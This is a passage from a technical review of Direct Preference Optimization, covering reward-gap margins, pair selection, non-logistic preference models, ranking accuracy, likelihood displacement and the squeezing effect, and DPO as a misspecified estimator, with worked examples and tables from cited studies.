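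Rho describes large gaps as scaled down by c in the same way, but the formula reduces them much less. Above the threshold, contrary labels keep a weight of 1, which prevents extreme weights on mislabelled pairs. With h = 5 and c = 0.2, the margin settles at 4.7, whereas scaling by c would give 1. The reduction can never exceed 0.69.

MADPO treats the learned reward gaps as correct during training, though Rho proves a guarantee that allows for errors in the reward model. On forum-post summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO beat β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β batch by batch, by about 5 percentage points at ordinary temperatures and 11.3 points at a high temperature.

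ODPO with a logarithmic offset gives less weight to near-ties, while MADPO amplifies small gaps. Both reportedly produced better summaries than DPO on the same collection of forum posts, although the experiments used different models and sources of scores. These improvements over DPO are therefore weak evidence for emphasizing either small or large gaps.

### Which gaps to train on

Developers can also use scores to decide which pairs to keep. Huang and colleagues describe two existing rules that often conflict. One keeps pairs with a large learned reward gap, because the difference in quality is clear. The other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, because the policy doesn't yet separate them. The first rule would therefore keep a pair with a large reward gap that the policy already separates well, while the second would drop it.

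They combined the two rules by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the learned reward gap. The two are equal at the ideal optimum, so the difference estimates how much remains to be learned. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the top 40% of pairs under each rule, and on a random 40% for comparison. The combined rule gave the best results for both models. Every subset was the same size, so data volume can't explain the difference, but the quality of the chosen outputs might, since pairs with large gaps tend to have better ones. The combined rule also depends on β, which scales the implicit margin. As β approaches zero, the rule ranks pairs by the learned gap alone, and as β grows, it ranks them by the implicit margin alone.

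Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reward gap from that of the chosen output's quality. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five outputs from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them. They measured success mainly by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The length control is a statistical correction that removes the advantage of longer answers. The starting model scored 12.7%.

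Training on about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, gave 36.5% when the best output was used as chosen and the worst as rejected. Keeping the best output as chosen but using the second-best as rejected shrinks the gap a great deal, yet the result fell only to 33.6%. Keeping the worst output as rejected but using the second-worst as chosen also shrinks the gap, but it makes the chosen outputs worse, and the result fell to 25.8%.

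Their second experiment varied the average scores more precisely.

| What changed | Average score of chosen outputs | Average learned reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outputs, gap large | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better outputs, gap small | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, better chosen outputs | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
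| Wider gap, somewhat worse chosen outputs | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

Raising the outputs' reward score by one point increased the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while widening the gap by one point increased it by 0.3 to 0.9. In the first two rows the gap stayed nearly constant, so the rejected outputs improved too. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap at "constant" chosen quality, but the average chosen scores in those comparisons differed by 1.44 and 0.58 points. The last two rows of the table are the better test of gap size because their chosen outputs were identical.

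Two further results from Pan and colleagues support their emphasis on the chosen outputs. When they kept the best outputs as chosen and let the current policy write the rejected ones, DPO reached 37.6%, while only imitating the chosen outputs reached 35.8%. They also prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent in this setting when β is small. But the source of the rejected outputs can matter even if their score matters little. Mixing in 10% of data with rejected outputs sampled from the model raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen outputs were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

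Tsai and colleagues' results from varying the minimum rating difference are consistent with this, although their experiment wasn't designed to separate the causes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds with GPT-4o as the rater.

| Minimum rating difference | Pairs | Average rating, chosen / rejected | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.6% |
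| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.1% |

The average rating difference grew from about 2 to about 5 and the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, yet the win rate stayed within 2.4 points. The quality of the chosen responses hardly changed. Perhaps neither gap size nor data volume mattered much here, or wider gaps made up for the loss of data. Each setting had only one run, and GPT-4o was the rater, opponent and judge, so the peak win rate at a threshold of 3 doesn't justify preferring that threshold.

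Fan and colleagues conclude that the right fixed margin depends on the reward gaps in the data. They start from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO defines the implicit reward as β times the average log-probability per token and subtracts the same constant γ from the reward difference in every pair. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on data with small gaps but changed it only from 31.5% to 30.2% on data with large gaps. However, they used β = 2 for the small-gap data and β = 10 for the large-gap data. Since γ corresponds to a difference of γ/β in average log-probability per token, a γ of 6 required a difference of 3 on the small-gap data and 0.6 on the large-gap data. The different β values could therefore account for much of the contrast.

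Their alternative, ξ-DPO, replaces the difference with a ratio. If a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected outputs, the method minimises

$$\left[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\!\left(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\right)\right]^2,$$

where LeakyReLU leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so pairs already past the target feel only a weak pull back. With averages of −1.0 and −1.5, the ratio is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Multiplying both averages by β would leave it unchanged, so β drops out. Fan and colleagues set the target ξ from the ratios that the model gives before training: between the 90th and 95th percentile for data with small gaps and between the 97th and 99.9th for data with large ones. They report that ξ-DPO outperforms existing methods on several benchmarks. But the ratio contains no quality scores. It measures how differently the model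 already treats two outputs, so it makes the target easier to set without putting the size of the reward gap back.

### If preferences don't follow the logistic curve

All the gap sizes in the first table depend on the logistic curve. If raters instead follow the cumulative normal distribution, another common model of choice, a preference probability of 73.1% means a gap of 0.62 rather than 1, and 99.3% means 2.47 rather than 5. Rescaling can't remove this difference, because the second gap is five times the first under the logistic curve but four times under the normal one. The order of two outputs depends less on the choice of curve. Under any increasing curve that passes through 50% at a gap of zero, the output that most raters prefer has the higher reward.

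Assuming the wrong curve also gives DPO inconsistent reward gaps. Suppose output A's true reward is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's, so A's is 2 above C's. If raters follow the normal curve, they prefer the higher-reward output 84.1% of the time for A and B, 84.1% for B and C, and 97.7% for A and C. The logistic curve converts these probabilities into gaps of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, but the first two add up to only 3.34. No policy can match all three gaps, and the compromise DPO reaches depends on how often raters compared each pair.

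Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses the same additivity to learn the curve from the data. He assumes the preference probability is some unknown increasing function of the reward gap. One comparison isn't enough to separate the function from the gap, but the gaps along a chain of outputs must sum to the gap between its ends. Enough varied comparisons among at least three outputs therefore determine all the gaps up to one positive constant factor. That factor doesn't matter if the developer limits KL divergence from the reference model instead of setting β, because the limit determines how far the model moves.

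One of Kallus's methods, PSPO, finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. DPO corresponds to fixing the curve as logistic in advance. Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the best policy within the KL limit as data accumulates. The proof gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that the model can represent that policy and that the comparisons cover the reference model's outputs. Fitting the curve can make the loss surface rough, so he developed two alternatives. The framework assumes one curve for all prompts. If raters are less consistent on legal questions than on recipes, the same preference probability corresponds to a different reward gap for each.

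## Does the preferred output become more likely in practice?

Under ideal conditions, the margin between two outputs settles at their reward gap, but the chosen output's own probability can rise or fall. In measurements on trained models, the policy often fails to rank the chosen output above the rejected one, and the chosen output is often no more likely than it was under the reference model.

### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

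In 2024, Chen and colleagues, who separated ranking accuracy from reward accuracy, worked out how high ranking accuracy could be if training were perfect. Suppose a share α of raters prefers y_w to y_l. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

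This is the odds formula for the optimal policy, with the raters' odds in place of the reward gap. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen output, the raters' odds are 4. If the reference model also makes the rejected output four times as likely as the chosen one, the ideal policy at β = 1 makes the two equally likely. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, which is about a million, and the chosen output becomes about 260,000 times as likely as the rejected one.

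That shift can still be too small, because the probabilities of whole replies also differ by large factors. If the rejected reply starts 20 units of log-probability ahead, the same raters' preferences at β = 0.1 shift the log-odds by only 13.9, so even the ideal policy still gives the rejected reply a higher probability.

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to AlpacaFarm, a public collection of comparisons, and set the result beside what four released models actually did.

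| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised median | Ranking accuracy per token | Idealised median per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The medians are over a range of β values. The last two columns divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes the penalty on long outputs. The models do slightly better than chance with this correction and worse than chance without it. The corrected figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution.

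The gap to the ideal is large, but several things affect its size. The developers may not have trained these models on AlpacaFarm, so part of the gap may come from failing to generalise to new pairs rather than failing to fit the training pairs. The ideal also depends on β, and for Gemma its minimum over the range of β was 67%. Where all raters agreed (α = 1), the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues used a value just below 1, which affects the result. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. On the other common datasets Chen and colleagues tried, preference-tuned models of that generation mostly stayed below 60%.

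### Why training seldom reverses a wrong order

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public set of dialogues, using three random seeds for each. They checked how the models ranked pairs from the training set, so the results don't depend on how the models handle unfamiliar data. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training had mainly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

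The reason lies in the reference model's head start. Let c be the log of the reference model's rejected-to-chosen probability ratio, so that c is positive when the initial order is wrong. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

With β = 0.1, the order of a pair that starts level changes once the loss falls below 0.69, its value at the start of training. The loss must fall below 0.13 for a pair with c = 20, and below 0.007 for one with c = 50. By the time the loss reaches 0.007, the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on training before its order changes. The hard pairs in the experiment were substantially longer than the easy ones. This fits the formula, because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so those of long outputs can differ by more.

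Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe the same weakness as a misallocation of effort. Suppose that β = 0.1 and the reference model ranks one pair correctly by 20 units of log-probability and another wrongly by 20. Both pairs begin with an implicit margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. When both reach a margin of 2, their weights are still equal, at 0.12, although the policy now ranks the first pair correctly by 40 units and considers the two responses in the second equally likely. Deng and colleagues propose a loss with a larger target for misranked pairs, and report better ranking accuracy than existing methods.

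DPO can solve its optimization problem correctly without reversing a wrong order, since even the ideal policy may keep that order. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this view. It scores a policy by what is in effect reward accuracy, with half credit for unchanged ratios, so both pairs in the example count as equal successes. Low ranking accuracy is therefore evidence against the ranking claim but not against the margin claim.

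### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Language models are deployed to write responses, so ranking accuracy is useful mainly if it rises and falls with the quality of those responses. Chen and colleagues tracked both during a Pythia 2.8B run, using a GPT-4-based judge to compare 500 of the model's responses with another model's. They also trained a series of models in which they multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. A factor of 0 removes this term, and a factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO.

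In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights stayed near their starting point. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that stage, so the usual sign of overfitting was absent. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing too hard to increase the margin damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The evidence is thin (one model size, one dataset, and prompts from the training set), but it shows that a model can get better at ranking the pairs while getting worse at answering the prompts.

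### How one step can lower the chosen output's probability

Chosen outputs often don't gain probability, though low ranking accuracy alone doesn't show this. *DPO-Shift* (2025), one of many reports of the pattern, finds that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected outputs fell over the whole test set after DPO, although it rose for outputs in some ranges of likelihood. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw the chosen outputs' log-probability fall throughout training when they tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another collection of instructions. Likelihood displacement is therefore not limited to a small model going over 100 pairs a thousand times.

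A little calculus explains how a loss that rewards the chosen output can make it less likely. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each output's log-probability fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To first order, and leaving out a positive factor common to all three, the resulting changes are

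$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta \log \pi(y_w) &= \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle,\\
\Delta \log \pi(y_l) &= \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2,\\
\Delta\,\text{log-ratio margin} &= \|g_w - g_l\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The third line is a square, so the margin grows whenever the two gradients differ. The first line is negative when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen output's gradient.

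Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the chosen and rejected outputs' log-probabilities are g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.5, 1). The step goes along g_w − g_l = (−0.5, −1). It lowers the chosen output's log-probability by 0.5 and the rejected one's by 1.75, so the margin grows by 1.25. Both log-probabilities increase with the first parameter, but the rejected one's increases faster, so the step reduces that parameter and makes both outputs less likely.

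Similar gradients alone don't lower the chosen output's log-probability. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product can't exceed that length squared, however closely they align, so the chosen output's log-probability can't fall. It can fall only if the rejected output's gradient has a component along the chosen gradient that exceeds the chosen gradient's length, which requires the rejected gradient to be longer. When that happens, the rejected output's log-probability always falls by more than the chosen output's, since the margin still grows.

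If the two outputs in the example each have a probability of 0.1, together they lose 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.225 (again up to the common factor), and the remaining outputs gain the same amount. An individual output z gains log-probability in proportion to ⟨g_z, g_w − g_l⟩, which does not depend on the reward of z. A high-reward output therefore gains only if the model represents it so that its gradient has a positive inner product with g_w − g_l.

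The calculation holds for one pair, one small step and plain gradient descent. In real training, the steps taken for every other pair also affect the probability of each chosen output, and common optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it.

### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long outputs, interference between many training pairs, or the SFT stage. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a setting simple enough to rule out most of these explanations. They gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed, with a one-token answer. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives the largest average drop in the preferred token's probability during training.

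| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
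| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The displacement in the "Yes over No" rows is mostly harmless, because "yes" with a capital letter and "yes" after a space are different tokens with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. Displacement in "No over Never" is catastrophic, because the model is trained to prefer one way of disagreeing to another and comes to agree instead. Results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO, a related loss.

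Their explanation uses token unembeddings. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed-length vector, called its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. When DPO trains on a one-token pair, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose unembedding points in a similar direction.

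As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, and that the unembeddings of Yes, No and Never are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). No minus Never is (1, −1), which points towards agreement because No is the less negative of the two words. A step of (1, −1) changes the scores of Yes, No and Never by +1, −1 and −3. If their probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, their log-probabilities change, to first order, by +1.9, −0.1 and −2.1. No becomes more likely relative to Never, as intended, but its own probability falls while that of Yes rises. Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the score of No and can outweigh this effect, so displacement does not occur for every such pair.

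### A similarity score for longer outputs

For outputs of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter as well, since each position has its own. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden embedding freely, and arrive at a score for each pair. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen output, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

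$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen output's probability. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. The score approximates the theory's exact expression, which has a coefficient for each pair of positions. Razin and colleagues set all of these coefficients to one after finding that most are positive in practice.

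To test it, they computed the score for every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, centred on the lowest score, the highest, and the three quartiles. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced worse displacement in all the models. The highest-scoring subsets produced severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring ones made the chosen outputs more likely.

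Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test. The first was edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one output into the other, and the second compared only the final hidden embeddings. In subsets selected by either measure, the preferred outputs almost always became more likely, whatever the subset's similarity rank. The edit distance result is a little surprising, because earlier work had traced displacement to pairs that differ by only a few characters, as pairs in mathematics and code often do. It suggests that textual closeness is a poor guide in general-purpose data, where few pairs are nearly identical.

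CHES scores partly reflect output length. In Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so each additional token in the rejected output tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected output is often longer than the chosen one. Similarity in this theory depends on the model, so a reader comparing the two texts might not recognize it.

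### When safety training weakens refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, refuse more. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, each model generated two replies. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant replies, and a reward model broke ties.

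DPO lowered the loss and undid part of the earlier safety training. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Helpfulness, which safety training often trades off against, was not part of the goal.

For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most pairs compared two ways of declining, as in "No over Never". Pairs with two replies of the same type also tended to have the highest CHES scores, which were normalised here to avoid simply selecting by length. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs with no refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full data.

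Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusals fell again. Adding an imitation term on the chosen replies also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the score. The filter discards at least 85% of the data, and a smaller dataset might by itself do less harm. The filter also tends to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply, which have a clear reward gap on the quality that matters. Selecting those pairs by hand might work nearly as well. The 512-pair experiments are better evidence for CHES as a predictor, because they held the amount of data fixed.

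### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely output

Ren and Sutherland described another route to the same outcome, which they named the squeezing effect. It arises from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. When a gradient step pushes down one token, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

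This example uses a position with four possible tokens, each with an adjustable score. The last two columns show the first-order change in log-probability, for a unit step, when training pushes down either the least likely token or the most likely one.

| Probability | Pushing down the token at 0.01 | Pushing down the token at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
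| 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

Lowering the probability of a token that the model would hardly ever produce moves probability from moderately likely tokens to the most likely one. If the lowered token is itself the most likely, all the others gain probability.

If the chosen and rejected tokens were at the same position and had independent scores, DPO's upward push would cancel the squeezing, and the chosen token would always become more likely. In whole replies, however, the model predicts each token after the two texts diverge from different preceding words, so DPO only pushes down on the rest of the rejected text. Because the model's parameters are shared, that push also affects other text, including the chosen output.

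*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO tends to do worse on a fixed outside collection than on on-policy data. A rejected output that the model has just written is already fairly likely, so pushing it down squeezes less. For outside data, the paper proposes including the rejected outputs in the SFT stage, which is counterintuitive but makes them more likely when DPO begins. In the experiments, the probabilities of other responses then declined more slowly.

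Two later papers trace the effect to more specific sources. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected outputs that the model already separates well. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient component from the rejected output remains disproportionately large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where pushing down rejected outputs makes errors grow quickly. That paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but it helps to distinguish the way a downward push redistributes probability (squeezing) from a fall in the chosen output's probability for any reason (displacement).

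Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compare the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen output y_w and the rejected output y_l. The derivative for the rejected output is larger in magnitude by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l), which grows without limit as the rejected output becomes unlikely. They conclude that DPO degenerates over time into suppressing rejected outputs, and that the probability these outputs lose spreads to outputs outside the data.

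The argument is weaker than it looks because, with respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives have exactly the same size, and both shrink as the margin grows. The derivative with respect to a tiny probability is large mainly because a given absolute change in that probability is a very large relative change, and the softmax cancels this factor. The observation behind the argument is still sound. In a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to responses that weren't in any preference pair. This took hundreds of passes over the same data, whereas language-model training typically uses one.

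Yan and colleagues also varied the source of the pairs when training two Baichuan models on mathematics. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight solutions written by the model itself. For the outside pairs, the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from a weaker model. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen / rejected output | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
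|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy / on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside / on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy / outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside / outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best with fully on-policy data, which also reduced the probability of rejected outputs most slowly, as the squeezing account predicts. The other results in the table are less consistent. The smaller model became clearly worse only when the rejected outputs came from outside the model, while the larger one improved on pairs drawn entirely from outside but not on mixed pairs. Solution quality also differed between sources, so likelihood under the model was not the only variable.

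### Preferences spread over many qualities

Won and colleagues argue that displacement can be part of what the preferences require, rather than damage done during training, as the explanations so far describe it. They divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference model, then rescale the ratios to sum to one. They call the result the differential information distribution because it describes what the update has added. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is low if the update favours a few outputs and high if it favours many.

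Raters of general instruction-following care about tone, format, accuracy and safety at once, so they should favour many different outputs. On this account, learning their preferences spreads the policy's probability over more outputs. Chosen outputs often lie near the reference model's peaks, so they lose probability as those peaks flatten.

Won and colleagues estimated the entropies with Mistral 7B. For UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy of the preferences was 464 to 696 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro, it was 694 to 882, compared with 418. The chosen outputs became less likely in both cases, as predicted.

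The link between entropy and displacement is a qualitative argument, and its converse fails in a simple case. In the earlier example, three outputs have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the differential information has an entropy of 0.83 nats, below the reference model's 1.03. Low entropy should mean that the policy reinforces outputs that were already likely under the reference model, but the probability of the reference model's most likely output falls from 0.5 to 0.18. This can happen because entropy doesn't measure which outputs the differential information favours.

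An experiment by Won and colleagues gives stronger evidence, whether or not the theory is right. They built a variant of DPO that widens the margin while raising the chosen output's probability and never raising the rejected one's, so it satisfies the likelihood claim by design. It did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks that depend on knowledge. On WildBench, a test of general instruction-following, it scored lower than DPO at every β they tried, with either of two training sets. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it won 19.6% of comparisons after training on Magpie-Pro, where DPO ranged from 18.5% to 23.4%, and 24.0% after training on the other set, where DPO ranged from 25.4% to 30.0%. For open-ended requests, keeping the chosen outputs likely did not help and probably hurt performance.

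### Where the explanations agree

All of these accounts trace the problem to what DPO does besides raising the probability of the chosen output, particularly its push against the rejected one. They also agree that the loss does not determine which outputs gain probability. They seem to disagree about which pairs are likely to cause the problem. Razin and colleagues point to pairs whose two outputs have similar representations in the model, and their most damaging example used on-policy pairs. In the squeezing account, the danger comes from rejected outputs to which the model assigns low probability, and on-policy pairs are a recommended remedy.

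Similar wording and an unlikely rejected output can both help meet the gradient condition for displacement, which holds when the rejected gradient's component along the chosen gradient exceeds the chosen gradient's length. Two refusals in similar words have well-aligned gradients. An unlikely rejected output tends to have a long gradient, because unexpected tokens contribute more to it than expected ones. A chosen output that is already very likely under the model has a short gradient, which also makes the condition easier to meet and may be one reason why SFT on the chosen outputs so often precedes displacement. On-policy sampling tends to shorten the rejected gradient but doesn't reduce its alignment with the chosen one, and it increases that alignment if the model's own replies are all much the same.

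Won and colleagues' account concerns the policy that training aims at, rather than the steps taken to reach it. So does the earlier result that an output loses probability at the optimum unless its reward exceeds β log Z. A chosen output's probability can fall because the optimum requires it or because a training step overshoots, and the fall looks the same in a training log.

### A falling curve that isn't displacement

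Training logs can also be misleading in the other direction. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, on about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen outputs rose at first, declined markedly after about 1,000 steps, and ended near +2, while that of the rejected outputs ended near −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement and says it causes the model's tendency to describe things that are not in the picture.

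With the paper's β of 0.1, an implicit reward of +2 means that the log-probability of a typical chosen output was about 20 units higher than under the reference model. The chosen outputs had lost some of an earlier gain, but on average they remained far more likely than at the start. This fits how the pairs were built, at least for image descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the chosen descriptions, so the reference model had probably given them little probability, which left a lot of room for an increase.

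The same DPO run lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on POPE, a test for invented objects, from 88.48 to 86.89. Huang and colleagues' loss, which pushes down the rejected output's likelihood less once the margin is large enough, kept the chosen reward near +10 and scored 89.22. The comparison suggests that their loss helps, but it doesn't show that DPO lowered the score by making chosen outputs less likely, because they had become more likely.

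## What if the model cannot represent the reward?

The ideal result assumes that training can set each output's probability independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so adjusting the probability of one output changes many others. Most reward functions therefore do not match the model's implicit reward under any parameter setting. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that when the true reward is one of these, DPO can produce a policy worse than the reference model, even with unlimited preference labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

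### DPO as a weighted projection

Let n_ij be the number of times the dataset compares outputs i and j, p*_ij the true probability that a rater prefers i, and p_ij the probability that the policy's implicit margin gives. The expected DPO loss on one comparison is

$$-p^*_{ij}\log p_{ij} - (1-p^*_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij}) = H(p^*_{ij}) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}),$$

where H is the entropy of the raters' choice. Training can't change the entropy, so minimising the DPO loss means minimising

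$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij})$$

over the policies that the model can express. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards within the model's reach, and a pair counts for more in the projection the more often raters compared it.

If that set contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some error must remain, and the counts determine which pairs have it. DPO's independence from the counts therefore depends on both Bradley–Terry and a policy flexible enough to represent the reward.

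### Three outputs and one parameter

The counterexample that Gopalan and colleagues give has one prompt and three outputs: a middle one with a true reward of 2, the best one with 3 and the worst one with 1. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the middle, best and worst outputs probabilities proportional to

$$(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1).$$

The reference model has t = 0, so each output has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. A positive t favours the middle output at the expense of the best one, and a negative t does the reverse. The average reward is

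$$2 + \frac{e^{-t}-1}{1+e^{t}+e^{-t}},$$

which is below 2 for every positive t and above 2 for every negative t.

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit margin | βt needed to match the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over worst | 1 | βt | 1 |
| Best over middle | 1 | −2βt | −0.5 |
| Best over worst | 2 | −βt | −2 |

No value of t matches all three gaps, so DPO's solution is a compromise. Suppose the two kinds of comparison that involve the best output are equally common. Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero shows that t becomes positive once middle–worst comparisons are more than about 3.65 times as common as either of the others, that is, once they make up more than about 65% of the data. At that ratio, the policy doesn't move. With β = 1 and a ratio of about 13, t is 0.5.

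| Output | True reward | Probability at t = 0 | Probability at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 0.333 | 0.506 |
| Best | 3 | 0.333 | 0.186 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Even the margin claim fails for the best and middle outputs when the DPO loss is as low as this policy class allows. The best output's true reward is 1 higher than the middle output's, but the implicit margin is 1 in the middle output's favour. The policy also gives the middle output a higher probability than the best one, the best output has lost probability, and the average reward has fallen.

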